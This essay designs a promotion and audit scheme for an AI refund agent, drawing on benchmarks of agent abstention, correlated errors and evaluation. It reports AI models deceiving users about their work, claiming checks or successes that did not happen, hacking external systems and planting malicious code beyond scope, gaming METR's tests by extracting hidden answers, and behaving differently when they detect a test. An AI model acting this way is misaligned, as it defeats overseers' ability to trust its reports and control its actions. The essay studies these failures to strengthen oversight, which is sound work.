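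Difficulty still predicts how agents do on average. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling. One agent attempted every task three times. Each time, its pass rate was highest on the easy tasks and substantially lower on the medium and hard ones, with modest differences between runs. So a retailer can reasonably expect its agent to do better on simple refunds than on complicated ones, but it still needs to test the simple ones.

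A refund agent may receive the same request from 100 customers and refuse some of them, which is inaccurate and unfair to those customers. People are inconsistent too, and variation from case to case accounted for the largest share of the differences in gastroscopy trainees' scores, but those cases involved different patients.

### One trainee's mistake and a thousand copies

A resident who has learned a wrong dose puts his own patients at risk until a colleague notices. Residents who trained elsewhere mostly won't make the same mistake, which is partly why a second opinion is useful. But if one copy of an agent has a flaw, so does every other copy with the same configuration.

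Suppose 100 retailers each employ a refund clerk, and each clerk has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding the rules on gift cards. On average one retailer has the problem, and the chance that more than five do is below 0.1%. If all 100 instead use copies of one agent, which has a 1% chance of the same flaw, the average is still one affected retailer, but there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all are. Each retailer's own risk is the same in both cases, but a supplier, insurer or regulator that deals with all 100 now faces a 1% chance that every one of them has the problem at once.

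Agents can also go wrong together, on a scale that is hard to imagine among medical residents. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that, in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test.

Having a different company's model check the first one catches fewer shared flaws than a retailer might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that, when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models with shared characteristics made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

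*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the same thing in forecasting. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered 568 questions about future events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers left out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

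We can estimate what this would do to a second check. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of wrong refunds, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, then:

share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of wrong refunds, they would both miss the same 1%. At a correlation of 0.2, which is in the human range, they would both miss 2.8%. At 0.77 they would both miss 7.9%, so the second reviewer would catch only about a fifth of what the first one missed. Error patterns in forecasting may not carry over to refunds, but the retailer should measure how often its checker misses the same cases before relying on it.

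Identical copies also have a considerable advantage. If ten copies of a frozen agent each have 300 clean cases, together they provide 3,000 cases of evidence about every copy, whereas ten residents with the same record provide little evidence about any one resident. The supplier can also fix a fault found in one copy across all of them, while a hospital has to teach each resident separately. To get this benefit, the retailers have to report faults to the supplier, and the supplier has to tell its other customers.

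### Whether the agent stops when it should

Residents don't always call for help when they should, but most know what it feels like to be unsure, and supervisors can ask about their doubts before letting them work alone. Most tests of AI agents measure only whether the agent finishes the task, not whether it asks for help when it should.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AgentAbstain* to measure whether agents stop when they should. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a contradiction between two documents, so that the agent should complete the first but refuse or ask a question on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets none of the pairs right.

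On average, the 17 models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped properly on 59.1% of the tasks they should have stopped on. The tasks came in pairs, one of each kind, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Skill at the task didn't help models stop, since a model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second. When the warning appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

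Some failures to stop properly do no harm. In 17.8% of the cases where the agent should have stopped, it took no action but didn't tell the user why. In another 22.3%, it went ahead. If 40 of the refund agent's 2,000 monthly requests should go to an employee, then at these rates it would take no action on about seven without explaining why, and wrongly act on about nine.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave agents software and database tasks with three to five necessary facts missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task mentioned "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

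| Model | Database tasks with all the facts | Database tasks when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Software tasks with all the facts | Software tasks when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
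| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The pass rates overstate the problem, because an agent that asks about three of four missing facts still fails. The share of missing facts the agents asked about is a fairer measure, but it is still low. The agents also asked many irrelevant questions. In the database tasks, only 54.3% of Opus 4.6's questions were about missing facts.

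Newer models have the same weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial quality control, where an early check can rule out later steps. For instance, an agent shouldn't analyse measurements from a gauge that is too imprecise. The cases came in pairs, with the same check passing in one and failing in the other. The agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should have stopped. In 174 errors, the agent correctly reported the result of the check and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

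The 19% comes from a strict rule under which an agent fails if it runs the forbidden analysis, even if its report then rejects the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports judged that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped. A supervisor who saw only the reports would therefore have a better opinion of these agents than one who saw their work, though still not a good one.

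Telling agents that stopping is acceptable can help them stop when they should. When Peng and colleagues did this, the top-ranked agent's correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but the share of times it rightly continued fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1's correct stops rose from 17% to 44% without any loss of correct continuations. Even with this instruction, 12 of the 13 agents stopped correctly less than half the time.

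Training can help as well. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, and it got better at both asking them and finishing tasks, including a kind of task it hadn't trained on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models made near-optimal decisions when researchers told them what errors and human reviews cost and gave them time to reason. If a wrong refund costs $40 and an employee's check costs $2, for example, a refund agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2/40, or 5%. To follow this rule, the agent needs a realistic estimate of that chance. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates noticeably better than older models' did.

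However, *Act or Escalate?* covers only yes-or-no predictions with known costs. It also finds that habits of asking for help differ greatly between models and cannot be predicted from a model's size or design. The retailer would have to measure its own agent, which might even ask too often. Utah's reviewers found that almost a third of the cases Doctronic's AI passed to them did not need their review.

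### A licence and a career at stake

A resident who falsely claims to have checked a blood test may lose his post and eventually his licence, so his career gives him a reason to be honest. The retailer can protect itself from further false reports by demoting its agent, but the prospect of demotion won't have discouraged the first one.

Supervisors also tend to see trainees' skill and conscientiousness grow together, but an agent can gain one while losing some of the other. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing challenging tasks without help, but that it deceived users about its work more often than its predecessor and was also worse about pushing ahead without asking permission. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*,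 it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

A retailer that looked only at completed refunds would probably have promoted this model over the old one. An employee checking the refund amounts wouldn't notice that the agent had claimed to read a delivery record it never opened, or had logged in to another department's system to get an answer.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had a related problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an unauthorised attack by planting malicious code in software that others rely on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway. The Institute ran these tests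 without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

Skill and good conduct sometimes go together, though. In Rabanser's customer-service tasks, each provider's most capable models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. But every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

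AI agents also face a trade-off between initiative and restraint. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that a model has to stay within scope but also avoid "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's test results, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, are similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most measures of this kind, but the new model is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

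An agent handling a refund has no career or legal liability to restrain it, so the retailer has to rely on technical limits and checks on what the agent reports. Defenders of agents can reply that a career at stake doesn't guarantee honesty, as Boeing's technical pilots showed when they deceived the aviation regulator, and that somebody is always accountable for what the agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website chatbot had given a customer about refunds. Such liability gives a company good reason to choose its agent carefully and check its work.

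### Tests that the agent can game

An AI agent often works on the same computer system that scores it, so it may be able to change its own score. People cheat in examinations, but a resident who operates in front of a surgeon can't improve his rating by changing the rating form.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for ways around the tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also put code in its interim submissions that would reveal the hidden tests METR used for scoring. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) therefore gave three estimates of the model's time horizon.

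| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, since this is far beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and long-term trends that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals.

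METR's usual method is the sensible one for a promotion, since an agent that reads the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the method depends on finding the cheating. A refund agent could do something similar without hacking anything. If the retailer's automatic scorer looks for a note that the agent checked the return policy, the agent could write the note without checking, which would raise its score without improving its refunds.

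METR also finds the result partly reassuring, because the model cheated fairly openly, which suggests that evaluators would notice worse behaviour too. It adds that a future model with far fewer detected problems might be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. If so, the retailer couldn't tell from a clean record alone whether an agent is honest or good at avoiding detection. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but says this changed none of its conclusions.

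Models can also detect that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it. If an agent behaves better when it detects a test, its test results overstate how well it behaves at work, much as attendance during probation overstated later attendance at the Italian bank. The retailer can reduce the problem by randomly choosing live cases for review after the agent has handled them, so that nothing in the request shows the agent which ones an employee will check.

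### What is easier to check in an agent

In other ways, an agent is much easier to assess than a resident. The software around it can log every action in order. Peng and colleagues used such logs to find agents running analyses that the agents' own checks had just ruled out. A surgeon who reads a resident's notes sees only what the resident chose to write down.

Logs of actions are more dependable than logs of reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less "monitorable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning. If the supplier provides a record of which files the agent opened, the retailer can still compare that record with the agent's claim that it checked a delivery. Most suppliers in Staufer's survey didn't provide such a record.

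The retailer can also replay a case and change one detail at a time, which a supervisor cannot do with a resident's patient. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, an engineer can rerun the request with a different date, different wording or a smaller sum until the answer changes. Rerunning the original request several times shows whether the agent makes the mistake every time or only occasionally.

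Test cases are also easy to produce. Liu and colleagues automatically generated their 263 pairs and the 42 simulated workplaces in which the agents worked. Three people independently reviewed 100 of the pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed. The researchers can generate new pairs whenever models may have seen the old ones in training.

Even a large test can mislead if its answer key contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 customer-service tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, the agents had looked less accurate, and often overconfident, partly because the answer key was wrong.

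## What would a promotion rule look like that keeps what transfers?

A promotion rule for the retailer's refund agent can keep much of the human schemes: permission for one named task, levels defined by how much supervision is required, a signature from an accountable person, written limits and an expiry date. It has to leave out anything that depends on there being a learner, such as a minimum time served or a requirement to improve.

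Suppose the agent is frozen and stores nothing between cases. Ten identical copies of it handle a total of 2,000 refund requests a month: 1,120 for ordinary returns, 800 for late parcels and 80 for damaged goods. The average refund is $100 for damaged goods and $40 for the other two types, and a wrong decision costs the retailer the amount of the refund. An employee takes four minutes to check a decision, which costs $2. These figures are invented, and a retailer would use its own.

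### The task description

The eight headings that ten Cate and Taylor recommend for a medical task need only small changes.

| Heading | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Title | Refunding customers for online orders |
| Specification and limitations | Identify the customer, find the order, apply the policy, pay the original card and reply. Not gift cards, bank transfers, suspected fraud, or more than $200 per customer in 30 days |
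| Harm if it fails | Money paid wrongly; customers wrongly refused; the same fault in all ten copies |
| Abilities that matter most | Applying the policy, exact amounts, stopping when unsure, truthful reports |
| Required before it pays alone | A clean result on planted hard cases; an account that technically can't exceed the limits |
| Evidence sources | Audits of live refunds, planted cases and action logs; not the agent's own reports |
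| Current level | Level 1 for each of the three types of refund |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the configuration or the mix of requests changes |

The $200 limit has to cover everything of value that the agent can give away. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a support agent that could get around a limit on refunds by issuing a series of small credits or by changing what a customer's account entitles them to.

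Wrong refusals belong under harm because the retailer may be legally responsible for them. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that under Australian consumer law, it can be misleading conduct by the retailer when its chatbot denies a customer a remedy they are owed or promises too much.

The last two headings change the most. A frozen agent has no expected development, so the entry records only its current level. Its skills don't fade either, but the evidence for them can go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent whose authority shrinks when a market disruption breaks the assumptions behind its tests. A courier strike could likewise make the refund agent's evidence out of date, because the late parcels it judged during the strike would no longer resemble those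 in its record.

### Four levels and the error rate each can tolerate

| Level | What the agent does | What employees do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts a decision | Decide and pay |
| 2 | Pays once an employee approves | Check every refund before payment |
| 3 | Pays alone | Check every refund by the next working day |
| 4 | Pays alone, within a cap shared by all copies | Check a random 10% |

Level 4 is out of reach for any type of refund that the law says a person must decide.

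The tolerable error rate follows from what the retailer is willing to lose:

tolerable error rate = monthly loss budget / (refunds per month × cost of a wrong refund)

With a budget of $1,600 a month, this gives 1,600 / (2,000 × 40), or 2%. The budget is 80 cents per refund, so for damaged goods, where a mistake costs $100, the tolerable rate is 0.8%. These limits apply at level 4. At level 3, an employee finds the mistake within a day or so, and if the retailer can then undo half the cost, it can tolerate twice the rate. At level 2, an employee stops the mistake before it costs anything, so the limit can be looser still. I would set it at 10%, because beyond that employees redo so many drafts that the agent saves them little time.

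The retailer also has to decide how often an agent may try. It allows two attempts a year at each promotion for each type of refund, and gives each attempt half of the usual 5% risk of promoting an agent that is too error-prone. The pass-mark arithmetic then gives these counts:

| Promotion | Late parcels or ordinary returns | Damaged goods |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 70 cases, at most 2 errors | 70 cases, at most 2 errors |
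| Level 2 to 3 | 178 cases, at most 2 errors | 449 cases, at most 2 errors |
| Level 3 to 4 | 509 cases, at most 4 errors | 1,278 cases, at most 4 errors |

The counts rise as supervision loosens, which fits ten Cate and Taylor's advice that a trainee who will stay supervised needs fewer observations than one who won't. Custom is a poor source for such numbers. One rule required gastroenterology fellows to complete 140 supervised colonoscopies before independence, but a study that ten Cate and Taylor cite found that all the fellows reached a 90% success rate only after 500.

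A frozen agent's older cases are still informative, but each promotion needs a fresh count because an agent that behaves differently when nobody approves its payments first would show it only at level 3. For late parcels, the three counts total 757 cases, or about four weeks' work. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time passes the last count 89% of the time, but one that is wrong 1% of the time passes only 42% of the time, although it is well within the limit. The retailer could promote more such agents by checking more cases.

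### What counts as a correct refund

An auditor counts a case as correct if the right customer got the right amount, the agent made the required checks before paying, and its reply to the customer was true. Wrongly refusing a refund is also an error. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which simulates a refund desk, penalizes wrongful refusals because a safety gate would otherwise score best by blocking everything. The auditor doesn't count cases the agent hands to an employee, but the retailer records their share, since an agent could keep a clean record by handing over every difficult case.

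The auditor has to look at the payment record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analysed 9,876 test runs by customer-service agents. In the settings where only the agent could act on the system, 44% to 52% of failures involved the agent claiming a success that hadn't happened. An auditor who relied on the agents' own reports would have counted about half of those failures as successes.

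The payment record isn't enough either. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated refund desk, such as paying without checking eligibility. An AI judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the faultless originals just as often, so it had detected nothing. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But it missed most of the invented promises he had added to replies, so a person still has to read what the customer was told.

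Mohammadi's desk is also a good source of planted cases. Its six scenarios are a full refund, a restocking fee, an expired return window, a non-refundable item, another customer's order and an order already refunded. Before promoting the agent to level 3, the retailer sends it 50 requests of each kind from test accounts. The customer is owed nothing in the last four scenarios, which account for 200 requests. If the agent pays none of these, the retailer can rule out a failure rate above 1.5% on such requests.

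The retailer should also plant fraudulent claims of its own. NRF's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), from the US retailers' trade association, puts fraud at 9% of returns, which would be about 100 of the agent's ordinary returns each month. ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online* reports a survey commissioned by Loop, which sells returns software, in which 62% of retailers named false claims of damaged or missing goods among the most common frauds. The planted cases for late parcels should therefore include customers who say nothing arrived when the courier's record shows a delivery. Over half of the retailers also regularly received a different or damaged item. The agent can't see what is in the box, so it should refund a return only after the warehouse has inspected the item.

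The retailer also plants known errors in the employees' queue, as Weber and Taneja recommend. If the employees miss more than one in ten, the current count is void.

### Signatures and demotion

The customer-service manager proposes a promotion, and the head of internal audit, whose budget gains nothing from fewer checks, signs it. Promotion to level 4 also needs the finance director's signature. The signers can't approve an agent that has failed its count. As with residents, they can refuse one that has passed, because they may know something the count doesn't show, such as a sale starting next week. The signers record which configuration of the agent they approved.

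Demotion needs no signature. Three events trigger it:

- If auditors find four errors among the latest 100 sampled refunds of one type, that type returns to level 3.
- If the agent pays on another customer's order, pays twice, exceeds a limit or records a check it didn't make, all types return to level 2 in all ten copies.
- If logs are missing or employees fail their planted cases, the affected types return to level 2 until the evidence is reliable again.

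With a 10% sample, finding four errors suggests the agent has made about 40, so a fault in how it handles late parcels costs roughly $1,600 before the first trigger acts. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time would set off that trigger by chance in fewer than one year in ten.

A demotion also has to apply to payments already in the queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the agent's authority a version number that changes whenever the authority does. The software that makes the payment rejects any request approved under an old number. So far its author has tested this only in simulated trading.

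### Changes to the configuration

| Change | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Spelling, greeting or tone | Reruns 300 past refunds; the level stays if no decision changes |
| Adding or replacing past cases that the agent consults | The same |
| A policy rule or a tool | Returns the affected types to level 2 and repeats the counts from there |
| A new release of the same model | Runs both versions side by side; types with more than 1% of decisions changed return to level 2 |
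| A different model family, retraining or a new power | Returns all types to level 2 with no record |

Tone is in the table because it can change who gets a refund. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested four models on retail cases under an ambiguous policy, varying the agent's persona. With all four models, agents told to be very helpful refused significantly fewer requests than agents told to be direct.

Past cases are included for a similar reason. Some refund systems show the model earlier decisions on similar requests. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) finds that new decisions shift towards the recorded outcomes, even when the policy and the facts stay the same. Automatically adding each month's decisions to the past cases could therefore change how the agent decides without anyone editing its instructions.

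### A cap shared by all the copies

The retailer sets one limit of $4,000 for all ten copies, covering everything they pay at level 4 between two reviews of the sample. If each copy had its own daily limit of $4,000, a fault in the configuration could cost $40,000 in a day. On a normal day, the ten copies together pay about $2,600 in refunds for late parcels and ordinary returns. Once they reach the limit, an employee has to approve any further refunds. The limit doesn't reset until somebody has reviewed the sample, so the retailer has to pay a reviewer at weekends or make some customers wait until Monday.

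The cap limits the damage from a sudden, general failure. It does little about a fault that affects one refund in twenty, because total payments would look normal. In the simulation in *Insuring Every Action*, a fixed cap reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287, while a gate with a risk budget reduced it to $147 and allowed slightly more authority. The simulation had five scenarios, so the figures are rough, but they are a good reason not to treat the cap as a substitute for audits. The cap also protects only this retailer. An insurer that covers 100 retailers using the same agent would have to add up their caps.

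### Late parcels: promoted, then demoted

Suppose the agent starts at level 1 on 1 March. In late-parcel cases, employees find one error in its first 70 drafts and two in its next 178 refunds, the maximum allowed. It pays none of the planted requests that don't qualify for a refund. At level 3, auditors find two errors in 509 cases, and in early April the head of audit and the finance director approve its promotion to level 4. Over the next six months, auditors find two errors in 480 sampled refunds.

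In October, the supplier announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The retailer runs the replacement, a new release of the same model, beside the old version for a month, and only the old version can pay. On ordinary returns, the two disagree in five of 1,120 cases, so that type keeps level 4. On late parcels, they disagree in 24 of 800 cases, or 3%. The old version was right in 20 of these, the new one in two and neither in two. The old version has made four errors in 989 cases, or 0.4%. Adding 2.5% for the cases only the old version got right and subtracting 0.25% for those only the new one got right gives the new version an error rate of about 2.7%. This is above the 2% limit, so late parcels return to level 2 when the retailer switches models.

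In 17 of the 20 cases, part of the order had arrived and the new version refunded the whole order. Engineers add an instruction about partial deliveries, and the count starts after that edit. The agent makes one error in 178 cases and then three in 509. It returns to level 4 in early December, having used both of the year's attempts. A retailer that expects more frequent updates should plan for more attempts and give each a smaller share of the risk.

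Without the side-by-side run, the retailer would have relied on the sample. At an error rate of 2.7%, a sample of 100 refunds has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least four errors, so the fault could easily have lasted for months.

### Damaged goods: kept under prior review

On damaged goods, the same agent makes two errors in its first 70 drafts and reaches level 2 at the end of March. The next count would take more than five months at 80 cases a month, but it ends after 71 cases, when an employee finds the third error. The agent has been refunding the full price for small scratches and accepting claims without asking for a photograph. Engineers instruct it to ask for one, and a new count starts in June. That count ends after 98 cases, also with a third error. Damaged goods stay at level 2 until the following March.

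This pattern is plausible. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) finds that agents handle complaints relatively well when the remedy is clear, as in a replacement or a disputed charge, and struggle when they have to investigate. Some retail work already stops at this level. According to Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay*, AI at Happy Returns, a company that processes returns for retailers, flags items that customers may have swapped for cheaper ones, but a worker makes the final decision.

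Over the next six months, employees check 480 more cases and stop 14 wrong decisions, or 2.9%. Each month, checking costs $160 and prevents about $233 in losses. Prior review is therefore the right permanent arrangement for this agent on this type of refund, and nobody has to treat it as a failed promotion.

### When the rule costs more than it saves

The main objection is that all this checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents. The table compares a year of late parcels under four approaches, for an agent as good as the one above and for one that is wrong 10% of the time. It assumes that planted cases, logs and sign-offs cost $3,000 a year, and that nobody notices the errors without review.

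| Approach | Agent wrong 0.4% of the time | Agent wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every refund | $19,200 | $19,200 |
| No review | $1,500 | $38,400 |
| The full rule | $8,900 | $22,200 |
| Start at level 4, with the same sampling, cap and demotion | $6,500 | $23,100 |

The full rule saves more than half the cost of permanent prior review if the agent is good. But compared with no review, it is worth its cost only if the retailer thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the agent is bad.

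The last row is a harder case. If demotion works, a bad agent that starts at level 4 makes about 40 wrong refunds before it loses its authority. These cost $1,600, slightly more than the $1,514 for the 757 qualifying checks. On these figures, the retailer should start late parcels at level 4 unless it is fairly sure that the agent is bad. This conclusion depends on how many errors the auditors catch and how much each one costs. If the auditors miss half the errors, the loss doubles. If each mistake cost $400, 40 of them would cost $16,000, and the qualifying checks would be worth buying even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that the agent was bad.

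The objection is right when mistakes cost very little. Suppose the agent also hands out 500 vouchers a month worth $5 each. Checking one costs $2, so a check pays for itself only if the agent is wrong more than 40% of the time. Even if it were wrong 10% of the time, a year of errors would cost $3,000, and the rule's fixed costs would be at least that much. A shared cap and an occasional look at the totals are enough.

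The rule also costs too much for rare tasks, where more supervision is cheaper. For a good agent handling $40 refunds, permanently reviewing every case in advance costs less than the full rule when there are fewer than about 280 cases a month. An agent that orders a dozen spare parts a month would need more than five years to complete the three counts, while an employee could approve every order for $24 a month.
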